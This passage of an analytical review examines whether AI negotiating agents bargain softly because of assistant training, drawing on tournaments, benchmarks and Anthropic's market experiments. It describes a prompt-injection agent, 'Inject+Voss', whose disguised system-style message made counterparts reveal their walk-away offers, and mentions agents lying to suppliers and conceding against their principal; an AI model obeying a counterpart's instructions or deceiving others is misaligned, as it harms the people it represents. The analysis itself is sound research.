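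They conclude that the model learned to cooperate in pre-training and that instruction tuning reduces this tendency. This is the opposite of what the popular explanation predicts, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one pair of models and the instruction-tuned model didn't receive the prompts in its usual chat format. In their wider experiments on finished models, the tendency disappeared when neutral labels replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect", so the models seem to have been responding to the words rather than the payoffs. In bargaining tests, a base model might likewise favour "accept" or "deal" because those words often follow an offer in ordinary text, much as people favour an option labelled "Agreement".

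### From cooperation to bargaining

A model that cooperates in a dilemma does not necessarily make concessions on price. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 finished models on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but in bargaining games against other models, average demands all fell between 32% and 51% of the total.

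Affonso concludes that cooperation and hard bargaining are independent traits. They may be somewhat linked, because Anthropic's models, the most cooperative, demanded only 32 to 41% in a game where both players name a share at the same time, while OpenAI's newest models demanded more. Even so, a very large difference in cooperation went with only a modest difference in demands. The results from *Coopshift* are therefore evidence against a general urge to please, but they provide little evidence about what price the same checkpoints would accept when selling something such as a bicycle.

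Affonso also found that cooperation changed greatly between generations of finished models. It fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's Flash models. All of these models had assistant training, so its effect on cooperation must depend heavily on the details of that training.

### Biases in other choices

Some writers also cite research on individual judgment as evidence that training distorts decisions. Affonso mentions experiments on moral dilemmas in which fine-tuning increased omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm caused by doing nothing to harm caused by acting. The bias was 45 percentage points in the models and 5 in people, but these figures don't measure how much the models differed from their own base versions. It is also unclear how the bias would affect a negotiation, because holding out could count as doing nothing, even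 though the agent loses the deal if the buyer leaves.

The Technion researchers cite a 2024 study by Itzhak and colleagues in which instruction tuning introduced cognitive biases that the base models did not have. Binz and colleagues cite other work in which human-like biases faded in newer models with more extensive training. Both findings can hold for different biases and different models. Neither is evidence that training biases models toward agreeing with a counterpart.

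### What else differs between the two versions

Base models are poor at following rules, which makes any comparison with trained models uneven. The Technion researchers got usable answers from them only by ending each prompt with an unfinished line of code. When they used a looser ending such as "Answer:", the probability the models assigned to valid decisions fell from about 90% to below 10%. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) found that role-play prompts, such as one asking for a game theorist's choices, had little effect on GPT-3 models without instruction tuning. A base model that doesn't follow the instruction to maximize profit may look firm or soft for reasons unrelated to its attitude toward the buyer.

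Most comparisons also treat several training stages as one. *M-CARE* (2026), a catalogue of behavioural disorders in AI models, suggests comparing base and instruct versions to isolate the effect of RLHF. That comparison would measure the combined effect of RLHF and supervised fine-tuning, and in *Coopshift* supervised fine-tuning often had the larger effect. Some of the 120 "aligned" models may not have had preference training. One is DeepSeekMath's instruct model, which Liu and colleagues use as their example of a model after supervised fine-tuning only. Three other pairs match a Python-specialized version of CodeLlama with a general instruct model that was not trained from it.

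These comparisons leave out the leading commercial models, which have no public base versions. In the Technion study, the gap between base and preference-trained models in predicting people's behavior grew with model size. In bargaining, it rose from 0.22 for models under 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those of 14 billion or more. The gap may be larger still in the biggest models, but nobody outside the companies that make them can check.

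### The experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would start from a fine-tuned checkpoint, which can already follow the rules, instead of a base model. Researchers would make three copies and train each with DPO for the same number of steps. The first copy would learn from ordinary preference data, and the second from the same kind of data, balanced so that the preferred answers were no more agreeable than the rejected ones on average. For the third, the researchers would choose the preferred answer in each pair at random, to show what the extra training does by itself.

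Each copy would then sell the item, which costs it 60, to a program that follows fixed rules and can pay up to 100. At every turn the copy would choose to accept, name a new price or leave, with these options given neutral labels and listed in random order. A short quiz beforehand would check that the model can work out what it earns from a price of 72. Some buyers should have limits below 60, and in some negotiations a second buyer should be waiting, so that walking away is sometimes right.

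The researchers could describe the results with two numbers. Let the probability that the seller accepts an offer *p* be

$$P(\text{accept} \mid p) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(p - t)}}$$

Here *t* is the offer at which the seller is equally likely to accept or refuse, and *k* measures how sharply its answers change around that point. A correlation does not distinguish a model that has become more consistent, which will have a higher *k*, from one that has become more willing to agree, which will have a lower *t*.

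The effect could be large. In the earlier worked example, preference training multiplied the odds of accepting by 7.39, which adds 2 to their logarithm. If *k* is 0.25, that lowers *t* by 2/0.25, or 8. A seller's turning point would fall from 84 to 76, for example, and its chance of accepting an offer of 80 would rise from 27% to 73%. Because the buyer follows known rules, the researchers could also calculate the most profitable *t* and see whether the change had cost the principal money. If the original turning point was too high, the change could have earned the principal more.

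If *t* fell only in the first copy, the preference for agreeable answers would be the cause. If it fell only in the first two, some other feature of the preference data, such as a preference for warmth, would be more likely. If it fell equally in all three, the content of the preferences wouldn't matter. If it didn't change in any copy but was already well below the most profitable level, the softness would have come from supervised fine-tuning or earlier. Testing the base model too, with a few sample negotiations to show it the format, would help show which.

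The comparison would need more than one model family. In *Coopshift*, the effect of the last training stage on contributions varied so much between families that an average over seven of them could detect only differences of about 19 points or more. If the effect on acceptance rates varies as much, detecting a 10-point difference would take about 30 families. Researchers could test many small models with public checkpoints and ordinary university computing.

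## Experiments with tough, warm and selfish instructions

People who can't retrain a model can still tell it to bargain harder. So far, such instructions have changed how agents talk and how often they reach a deal more reliably than they have changed the prices agents get. Switching to a stronger model has improved prices. This suggests that weak bargainers mostly lack skill and are not just held back by politeness. The evidence is modest, though, because people chose their own instructions in the largest experiments.

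### What a change of instructions can show

It isn't safe to judge a soft agent's negotiating skill by how it responds to a tough prompt, whether or not the prompt helps. The usual argument is that if the prompt makes the agent profitable, the agent must have had the skill all along, hidden by its default manner, and if the prompt doesn't help, the agent probably lacks the skill.

Suppose the seller with a cost of 60 always splits the difference between its own asking price and the buyer's first bid. It opens at 95, the buyer bids 65, and they settle at 80. If the principal then tells it to be ruthless and start at 115, and the buyer still bids 65, they settle at 90. The seller is as willing to concede as before. It earns 10 more because the person who wrote the prompt gave it a better opening price, which an agent with no bargaining skill could also have used.

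A tough prompt can also change the seller's wording without changing its offers. For example, "I'd be delighted to do 80" becomes "80, take it or leave it". Any change in the seller's profit then comes from the buyer's reaction to the tone, not from the seller being firmer.

A tough prompt's failure is just as hard to interpret. An agent that gains nothing from the prompt may not know when to stop pushing. But it may also have been close to the best available price already, or its counterparts may have had good alternatives and left. Or preference training may have made the habit of giving way so strong that one sentence in a prompt can't override it. This is the strongest form of the popular explanation, so the prompt's failure isn't clear evidence against that explanation.

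Even if a prompt clearly succeeded, that would not show why models negotiate softly by default, because a model that had picked up polite haggling from human text would respond to the prompt in the same way. The Technion study tried selfish and fair prompts on base models, but only to predict people's choices.

### Early experiments with personas

Researchers began testing persona prompts on a large scale in 2024. Federico Bianchi and colleagues built NegotiationArena, a set of games in which language models traded resources, divided a sum of money and haggled over a price. An agent told to act desperate earned about 20% more against a standard GPT-4. Insulting the other side also raised payoffs.

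These results reveal more about the model on the other side than about the prompted one, though they are often taken to show that a prompt can make a model a better negotiator. Pleading poverty doesn't change what a deal is worth to GPT-4, so if GPT-4 gave up more because its counterpart sounded miserable, it was being accommodating. TERMS-Bench later found something similar when models lost money after a program's messages hinted at its mood. Sympathy can't explain why insults also worked. A tendency to avoid conflict might explain both effects, but so might a tendency to treat a strong emotional message as information about how far the other side will go.

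In another 2024 study, Yin Jou Huang and Rafik Hadfi gave agents personalities based on the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe people, such as agreeableness and neuroticism. They ran 1,500 simulated bargains and found that the agents reproduced patterns known from human negotiators. So a model can act out a disagreeable bargainer as well as an agreeable one when asked. But a model that has read about agreeable people can imitate them without being able to judge which style works best in a particular negotiation.

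AgreeMate, a third project from that year, combined prompts with fine-tuning and step-by-step reasoning to teach models to haggle. Its agents improved, but because it used several methods at once, the improvement is weak evidence about the effect of manner alone. The models used in all three projects are now several generations old.

### The MIT competition

The largest test of bargaining styles is a tournament that Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran in February 2025. Participants from more than 40 countries each wrote a prompt for an AI negotiator. The agents then bargained with one another over the price of a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job, in more than 180,000 negotiations. All the agents ran on the same model, so differences in their results had to come from the prompts and from chance.

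MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that agents designed to be warm and kind consistently outperformed cold and ruthless ones. One ruthless prompt, "The Art of the Deal", told its agent that fairness didn't matter, "only winning". Other agents routinely walked away from that agent, so it gained little.

Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms when they did reach a deal, and that warmth wasn't enough unless agents also pressed their own interests.

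To measure the size of these effects, the researchers had GPT-4.5 score every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and, separately, for dominance. They then estimated how the results changed with each score across about 120,000 of the negotiations. The table compares the two ends of the warmth scale for a prompt with no emphasis on dominance.

| Predicted result | Warmth 0 | Warmth 100 |
|---|---|---|
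| Deal rate, chair | 55% | 73% |
| Deal rate, rental and job contracts | 57% | 73% |
| Points per negotiation, several terms | 1,199 | 1,458 |
| Points per closed deal, several terms | 1,804 | 1,744 |

Warm agents earned about 3% fewer points in each deal but more points overall, because they closed more deals. For example, suppose the seller has a cost of 60 and the buyer would pay up to 100. If a cold seller closes 57% of its negotiations at a price of 84, it gains an average of 13.7 per negotiation. A warm seller that gains 3% less from each deal but closes 73% of its negotiations averages about 17.

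Dominance had a smaller, opposite effect on closed deals. Going from 0 to 100 on that scale added about 41 points per deal, or roughly 2%, when there were several terms to settle. It made no clear difference to the price of the chair, or to average results when failed talks were included.

Warmth in this tournament mostly helped keep the counterpart at the table, and it came with very little accommodation. A prompt could change an agent's manner a great deal while barely affecting its willingness to give money away, which counts against the popular explanation's assumption that politeness and generosity come from the same source. The best-known example is Therapist 2.0, whose creator told it to build rapport above all else, and also to use what it learned by listening to "get every drop of value you can" from the deal. It did well both at reaching deals and at claiming value.

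Almost a third of the tournament's negotiations over the chair ended without a deal. That is a much higher share than most models in TERMS-Bench lost when a deal made sense, although the tournament's agents also ran on a model that had been through assistant training. Agents with their own instructions evidently can refuse, and they refused most readily when the other side was unpleasant. Leaving because the other side is rude may still be a mistake, since a rude offer of 80 is worth as much as a courteous one, but it is not the mistake we would expect from agreement bias.

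### What the tournament leaves open

Participants wrote whatever prompts they liked, so warmth wasn't assigned at random, and someone who thought to include empathy may also have written a more careful prompt in other ways. Some of the prompts at the cold end of the scale were also just bad. One, called "Loser", scored zero for both warmth and dominance, and its full text was "Be the worst negotiator possible". Prompts like that make coldness look worse than it is. A fairer test would compare versions of one competent prompt with and without friendly sentences.

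The evidence is also weaker than the number of negotiations makes it look. A few hundred people took part, so the comparison rests on a few hundred prompts, each used in hundreds of negotiations. Warmth and dominance together explained less than 1% of the variation in what agents earned. Some of the rest came from the counterparts, who differed just as much, but much of it must have come from parts of the prompts that neither score captured.

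The organizers also judged agents partly by the impression they made on their counterparts. Someone selling a chair to a stranger has little reason to care about that impression, though a firm that will deal with the same supplier next year has more reason to. The counterparts were also language models, which may rate friendly messages highly for the same reasons human raters do.

Curhan cautions that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side will stay even if the other treats it badly. *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive* found that the advantage of warmth can disappear altogether in negotiations between people.

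### Obeying the other side

"Inject+Voss", one of the most successful agents at claiming value, used a disguised message rather than charm or aggression. It sent its counterpart what looked like an instruction from the system running the negotiation. In it, the agent asked for three offers, from an opening bid to a best and final one, and promised that the answers "will not be visible to me". Many counterparts complied, revealing the worst deal they would accept. The agent then rejected any offer less favorable to it than that by asking "How am I supposed to do that?", a question from a popular negotiation manual.

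This is one of the clearest cases of a model serving the wrong party. The counterpart had no authority to give the model instructions, and by following them the model directly harmed its principal. The result also fits the explanation based on assistant training in one respect, because models learn to obey instructions mostly after pre-training. Walsh writes that the agents were vulnerable because developers design them to follow instructions.

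But obedience is different from agreeableness. The trick worked by disguising who was speaking, so a model that gave no weight to the buyer's feelings could still be fooled. Teaching a model to distinguish its principal's instructions from everything else in the conversation would stop the attack, but it might not keep a seller from dropping its price from 95 to 80 because the buyer sounds disappointed.

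The overall winner, NegoMate, had a prompt that made it prepare before every negotiation by working through its goals, the importance of each term and the point at which it should walk away. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and still ranked near the top for the value it claimed. Prompts like this, which tell an agent what to think through rather than how to behave, test skill more directly than personas do.

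### Real goods and real money

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents negotiate over real goods rather than in a simulation. In December 2025, Claude briefly interviewed 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each employee received a $100 budget. The agents then posted advertisements on Slack, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. In the run whose deals were carried out, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people exchanged the goods afterwards.

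Some participants wanted a tough agent, including one who told Claude to negotiate hard and "lowball at first". Another participant worried that his coworkers would think he was a haggler. Anthropic had Claude read all the interviews and sort them by whether the person had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more. But these sellers had also asked for about $26 more on average, and after Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference fell to about $1, which could easily have been chance. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more, which could also easily have been chance.

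Adjusting for asking prices can hide a real gain. Suppose two sellers will each accept as little as 60. One asks 80 and sells at 70, while the other asks 106 and sells at 83. Both keep half of the gap between their asking price and their minimum, so by that measure they are equally firm, but the second earns 13 more. A high opening price is part of tough bargaining, so the extra money still counts as a gain for the principal. The adjustment does show that the agents added little of their own. The person set the ambitious price in the interview, and also telling the agent to be aggressive made no clear difference.

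Another possible explanation is that the aggressive sellers owned more valuable items. Someone selling a snowboard will ask for more than someone selling a bag of ping-pong balls, whatever their temperament. Each participant's instructions stayed the same in every run, so Anthropic could not compare the same item sold by an aggressive agent and by a gentle one.

### The stronger model's advantage

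Anthropic could make that comparison for the choice of model. It ran the market four times in parallel without telling the participants. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The same person, with the same goods and instructions, could therefore have a strong agent in one run and a weak one in another.

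People represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. This is a large difference, since the average participant took part in between five and six deals in the run that counted. Forty-four items sold in both mixed runs, once by Opus and once by Haiku, and Opus got $3.64 more on average. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

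Across all 782 deals in the four runs, Opus got an estimated $2.68 more as a seller and paid an estimated $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Because Opus did better in both roles, rules that favor one role, like those that helped sellers in the Yale tournament, don't fully explain its advantage.

Anthropic concludes that model quality mattered much more than instructions. The table shows the comparable estimates. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the published estimates and p-values.

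| Comparison | Estimated effect | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive seller, chance that an item sells | +5.2 points | −8 to +18 |
| Opus as seller, chance that an item sells | +6.6 points | 0 to +13 |
| Aggressive buyer, price paid | +$0.56 | −$3.30 to +$4.50 |
| Opus as buyer, price paid | −$2.45 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |

The model's effect on prices is fairly well established, but the lack of an effect from instructions is not. The experiment might have missed a saving of $3 per item from aggressive instructions, which is more than Opus saved its buyers. The estimated effects of the model and the instructions on the chance of a sale are almost the same size. Reliably detecting a $2.50 saving from aggressive instructions would take about five times as much data, or a design that removes more noise by testing different instructions on the same buyer.

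The deals also weren't a random sample. Anthropic points out that if Opus was better at finding promising trades, the price estimates may overstate how well it haggled. Finding good trades is useful in an agent, but it is a different skill from haggling.

### A cowboy buys a bicycle

One participant, Rowan, asked for an agent that would talk like an exasperated cowboy, down on his luck, who would be much happier if he could only have what he was negotiating for. This is close to the desperate persona from NegotiationArena. Opus played the role elaborately, tipping its hat, wiping away tears and describing the holes in its boots.

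Its bargaining was ordinary. The advertisement seeking a bicycle disclosed the cowboy's whole budget of $100 to every seller. A seller's agent asked for about $75. The cowboy pointed out that the tires and a latch needed work and offered $55. The seller suggested splitting the difference at $65, and the cowboy accepted at once.

The cowboy persona changed every sentence without any visible effect on the numbers. Anthropic cites it as evidence that its agents were good at following instructions, so aggressive prompts didn't fail simply because the agents ignored them. But playing a cowboy, like sounding aggressive, is a matter of style. Bargaining aggressively also requires deciding when to refuse, and an agent might follow instructions about style perfectly but hardly follow instructions about bargaining at all. To check whether this happened, Anthropic would have to compare, round by round,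 the offers that aggressive and gentle agents made in the same position.

The exchange also shows why a principal may not notice weak bargaining. It was charming and ended in a deal at $65, which was less than the seller had asked. People can see an agent's manner for themselves, but to judge its skill they would need to know what another agent would have got. In the survey after the experiment, participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 to 7, where 4 was balanced. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model in one of the mixed runs, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

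### Trading books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about their reading. Their agents then tried to trade these books for ones the employees would like more. Participants also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could score how well each agent did.

Afterwards Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times, changing the models and the instructions. This removes the main weakness of Project Deal, because the same person's agent can try several styles with the same book and preferences. Consistent with the earlier result, the model an agent ran on affected its negotiating outcomes more than its instructions did.

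凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, says that agents told to be tough and ruthless had a slight edge. This result favors tough prompts more than anything in Project Deal does. It also differs from the MIT tournament, where ruthless agents often ended up with no deal. One possible reason is that everyone on the trading floor was there to swap a book and had little to gain from walking away. Curhan expects warmth to matter less in that situation.

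凤凰网 reports that some of the more cooperative agents conceded on purpose, accepting books lower on their lists so that every agent in the experiment could bring one home. This is the most direct sign in any of these experiments of an agent giving something up for others. It looks more like concern for the whole group than a response to pressure from a particular counterpart.

It is less clear whether the concession was wrong. The event was meant to send everyone home with a summer read they would enjoy, and an employee might well have made the same choice for a colleague. Someone who had hired an agent to trade with strangers would probably object. The concession suggests that agents sometimes serve other people as well as their principal, which a simple desire to agree with whoever is speaking wouldn't explain. They could have learned this concern for others from assistant training or from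 human writing about fairness.

Anthropic seems to regard how hard an agent should bargain as partly a design question. According to 凤凰网, people familiar with the company's thinking say it has asked law firms how lawyers look after a client's interests while still aiming for a fair outcome. Anthropic declined to comment. If developers train agents to leave something for the other side, a surplus share below the maximum will be an intended result rather than a side effect of politeness.

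### Firmness with poor information

Anthropic found that the trading floor fell short of the best possible result mostly because agents knew too little about the people they represented, and less because of how they traded. After the short chat, an agent's ranking of two books matched its person's ranking 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This limits what any bargaining style, even a ruthless one, could achieve. If an agent holds out for the book it ranks higher and gets it, its principal is better off with probability 0.61 and worse off with probability 0.39. If the gain and the loss are equally large, the average benefit is 0.61 − 0.39, or 22% of what it would be with perfect knowledge.

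For the same reason, concessions lose less than they appear to. An agent that settles for its second choice gives up, on average, only about a fifth of the apparent difference. So the small effect of tough instructions in Project Swap doesn't prove that the agents lacked the skill to bargain hard, since there may have been little to gain from it. Firmness could be worth more in a price negotiation, where the principal's interest is always clear because a seller always prefers 88 to 80.

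Poor information should have reduced a stronger model's advantage in the same way, yet the choice of model still mattered more. A stronger model may have guessed people's tastes more accurately from the same chat, which would help it even if it haggled no differently.

### What manner can and cannot fix

Telling agents to be tough did not bring large, easy gains in either of Anthropic's markets, and in the MIT tournament the friendlier agents earned more. Tough instructions should have brought such gains if assistant training had left the models capable of bargaining well but timid. The choice of model made a clearer difference than the instructions. These results are roughly what one would expect if skill accounts for most of the difference between good and bad negotiators.

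Comparing Opus with Haiku does not isolate skill, since their preference training may also have differed. A stricter test would compare how much a tough prompt helps a strong model and a weak one. If a polite default keeps models from using their full ability, the strong model should gain more because it has more unused ability, whereas the weak model should gain more if the prompt mainly supplies a missing strategy. An experiment like Project Swap could check this directly, because it can vary both models and instructions for the same trades.

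Some evidence from the office shop shows that instructions can matter. Better prompts there reduced unwise discounts, and models told that only their bank balance counted have gone as far as lying to suppliers. The difference may lie in what the agent had to do. Refusing to give away a bag of chips takes only a willingness to say no, which a prompt can supply. Getting $65 instead of $38 for a broken bicycle requires estimating how much the buyer will pay and how long he will keep negotiating, and telling an agent to be ruthless doesn't help it estimate either.

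If that is right, manner and skill account for different failures. Eagerness to please could well explain why agents give away free items and discount codes, where firmer instructions help most. It is a weaker explanation for mediocre prices in ordinary haggling, where friendly agents can do well and tough ones often do no better. A more direct way to find out what weaker agents are missing is to test agents that are told what to estimate or given the counterpart's preferences.

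## Tests of the rival explanations: strategic skill and knowledge of the other side

Stronger models bargain better than weaker ones in most tests that compare them, and the strongest almost never accept a deal that loses money. This suggests much weak bargaining comes from a lack of skill. But all the models in these tests had already been trained as assistants, and the stronger ones usually differed in their later training too. Knowing what the other side wants helps less than bargaining theory predicts. Agents that know this find slightly better deals for the two sides combined, but the other side tends to get the extra value.

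### Older and newer models in a supply contract

In the supply-chain study *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. They have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity *q* and a total payment *T*. If *D* is demand, their expected profits are

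$$\pi_B = 60\cdot \mathbb{E}[\min(D,q)] - T \qquad\qquad \pi_S = T - 30q$$

The quantity determines the size of the surplus, and the payment only divides it, because the payment cancels out when the two profits are added. The game therefore separates skill at finding a good contract from firmness in dividing the gains. The best quantity equals average demand, which gives the two sides about $2,161 to share when demand is high and $961 when it is low. Sellers who made the first offer proposed about 60 units on average. If a low-demand buyer accepted that quantity, the two sides would have only about $595 to share.

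The study tested three models from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and each model bargained against itself. The oldest three, which the study calls "baseline" models, are finished chat assistants rather than base models.

| Tier | Models | Surplus lost | Loss-making deals | Rounds | Surplus lost, counting delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 1.11% | 0.0% | 3.25 | 34.7% |
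| Middle | GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 3.59% | 0.6% | 2.93 | 32.0% |
| Oldest | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 8.98% | 19.2% | 2.75 | 34.6% |

The oldest models accepted far more bad deals, but they also missed more good ones. They failed to reach a deal in 3.2% of negotiations, even though there was something to gain in every one, while the flagships always reached a deal. Poor calculation could explain both the bad deals and the missed ones, whereas eagerness to agree could explain only the bad deals.

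The details of the bad deals also suggest that calculation errors caused them. A seller can check for a loss by multiplying the quantity by $30, while a buyer has to estimate expected sales under uncertain demand. Buyers lost money in 109 of the 138 loss-making deals and sellers in 29. If the models had agreed in order to please the other side, sellers should have lost money about as often as buyers. Qwen2.5-14B is an exception, since sellers lost money in about half of its loss-making deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only one of the three oldest models that can reason at length before answering, made loss-making deals in 2.9% of its negotiations, compared with 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini.

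The stronger model was also firmer when models from the same company met. When GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini, it kept 64.8% of the surplus and earned $931 on average. When GPT-5-mini was the seller, it kept 47.7% and earned $680. GPT-5.2 also held out longer as a seller, for 2.46 rounds compared with 2.03. Opus had a similar advantage over Haiku in Project Deal.

However, holding out delayed the deal, and in the main experiment each round of delay cut the deal's value to each side by 10% to 60%, depending on how patient that side was. With this loss included, the flagships did no better than the oldest models, and all of them did much worse than ideal bargainers, who would have lost only 3.6%. The tier of the model also explained less than 5% of the variation in surplus between negotiations, so results varied widely within each tier.

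### GPT-5 against business students

Comparing assistants with people is a better test of whether assistants are weak negotiators in absolute terms. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had MBA students bargain with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course at an elite American business school. In one exercise, the students played the seller of a property and GPT-5 played the buyer. Across 68 completed negotiations, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus. If the seller's cost were 60 and the buyer's limit 100, that share would mean a price of about 76.

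GPT-5 has had full assistant training, and it had one of the best reputation scores of the 13 models in the wider test. Assistant training evidently did not leave it weaker than these students. But the students never played the buyer, so some of the gap could come from the roles. Both sides played both roles in a job negotiation with seven terms. The students, who had just been coached in that kind of bargaining, took 53.8%, a lead that chance could easily explain.

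GPT-5 is not typical of all models. The researchers began with 326 models and kept only 13 for the wider test, partly by removing those that didn't reliably walk away when no deal made sense, so the test can't show how common that failure is. Even among the 13, a few models sometimes accepted deals worse than their alternatives. These included GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which each did so in 2 to 3% of cases.

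The researchers suggest that these models may be biased toward closing deals. But the same three models scored only between 5% and 15% on the benchmark's measure of numerical accuracy, while GPT-5 scored 99.6%. An agent that can't calculate what a deal is worth may accept a bad one even if it isn't eager to agree.

### Separating skill from later training

The models in each of these comparisons differ in more than skill, as Opus and Haiku do. GPT-5.2 differs from GPT-4o-mini in both size and preference training, and had extensive reinforcement learning on reasoning.

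Comparing different sizes of one model family removes some of this problem. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared six versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models haggled over real cars, electronics and houses, first with each other and then with DeepSeek-R1. Larger models got better prices both as buyers and as sellers. Models in one family usually have similar training, so this is better evidence for the skill explanation than a comparison of different generations. But the same preference data can affect small and large models differently, and the researchers didn't test the base versions.

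Their main tournament, with nine models, also shows how weak bargaining can look like agreeableness. GPT-3.5 closed more deals than average but made the least money. Most of the other models earned about 9.6 times its profit when selling. GPT-4o-mini earned the highest profit per sale but made too few sales.

Buyers also settled more readily when they had larger budgets, although they had instructions to get the lowest possible price. The seller couldn't see the budget, so extra money should have made little difference once the buyer could afford the retail price. A buyer would make this mistake if it treated its limit as a target, or if it kept conceding until it reached its limit. Part of the pattern is automatic, because a buyer with a very small budget can only close deals at low prices.

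Changing how long a model thinks doesn't change its training. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* varied GPT-5.2's reasoning effort and found that more effort shortened the talks but didn't significantly change the total surplus or the buyer's share. But the buyer and seller were the same model with the same effort, so both could have bargained better without changing the buyer's share. Giving extra effort to only one side would be a better test.

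### Differences between developers

In the supply-chain study, a model's tier predicted how much surplus the two sides created much better than it predicted how they split it. When each model bargained against itself, buyers took an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Flagship models from different companies then bargained with each other.

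| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.7% | 47.9% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.7% | 43.3% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | about 60% | 27.3% | about 44% |

Qwen3-Max did better than GPT-5.2 as a buyer but much worse as a seller. General agreeableness or a general lack of skill should have hurt it in both roles. Its reasoning suggests a narrower problem, which is that as a seller it tended to add a margin to its costs and ignore how much the buyer had to gain. It also settled on worse quantities as a seller. Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, tried to claim 82 to 92% of the surplus with its first offer.

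The differences between developers' models persisted when the agents exchanged only numbers, so polite language wasn't necessary to produce them. The researchers argue that a universal effect of RLHF doesn't fit these results, because it should have pushed all three companies' models in a similar direction. This is a good argument against a uniform effect, but it doesn't rule out preference training as a cause, because each company chooses its own raters, guidelines and reward models. The researchers themselves list reward criteria and annotation guidelines among the possible causes.

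Research on simpler games also suggests that training affects models' behavior in ways that skill doesn't explain. Among the 25 models that Affonso tested on 38 games, coordination scores ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85 and competitiveness scores from 0.28 to 0.38. Cooperation rates varied much more, and they were more closely related to who developed the model than to its size, generation or reasoning ability.

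The clearest example is the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where betraying the other player always scores higher because they can't retaliate later. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine, then never in round ten, the last. Both are strong models, so Opus probably understood the incentive, although Affonso can't rule out that it didn't apply that reasoning.

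But Opus cooperated 92.8% of the time after the other player had cooperated, and only 4.5% of the time after a betrayal. A model that tried to please everyone would have cooperated much more often after a betrayal. Llama 3.3 70B came closer to rewarding bad treatment, since it cooperated 14.3% of the time after cooperation and 22.2% after a betrayal.

The nine most advanced models played only against programs with fixed strategies, some of which always cooperated, while the other models also played each other. This difference in opponents may exaggerate the gap in cooperation between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano, which cooperated least. It can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its opponent had cooperated. Affonso attributes competitive skill to shared pre-training and differences in cooperation to later training. This is plausible, but the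 study observed only finished models.

### Habits that strong models keep

Strong models also make some mistakes that don't depend on how accommodating they are. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) ran 100 price negotiations between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 between two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The seller's cost was between 20 and 40, and the buyer's limit was between 60 and 80. Both models showed anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number mentioned. The opening price strongly predicted the final one, with rank correlations of 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini after adjusting for the seller's cost and the buyer's limit.

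Some correlation between the first offer and the final price is reasonable, because buyers can learn something about the seller from that offer. In these games, however, the final price was often very close to the first offer. Buyers who move the price so little could be anchoring or giving in, and the correlation doesn't distinguish between the two.

The sellers' opening prices clustered at round numbers, especially 50, whatever the item had cost. Sellers' costs averaged 30 and buyers' limits averaged 70, so a price of 50 often split the surplus evenly. A habit of naming round numbers would therefore often produce even splits, so the shares alone don't show that the models cared about fairness.

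The people tested in *LLM Rationalis?* adapted to their situation, unlike the four models, which kept aiming at the same fixed points.

### Sellers who know what the buyer wants

A seller who knows that the buyer badly wants quick delivery can ask for something valuable in return. Cosentino and colleagues tested whether agents do this in the ten-term car sales described earlier, with two copies of Qwen3-235B playing buyer and seller. They varied which agents knew the other side's preferences and ran 100 negotiations for each condition. An informed agent received a list of what the other side considered critical, important or flexible.

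The researchers scored a contract *x* for each side on a scale from 0, the point at which walking away is just as good, to 1, its ideal contract:

$$\tilde{U}(x) = \frac{U(x) - d}{\max_x U(x) - d}$$

*U* is the value of the contract to that side and *d* is its value for walking away.

| Who was informed | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Combined | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
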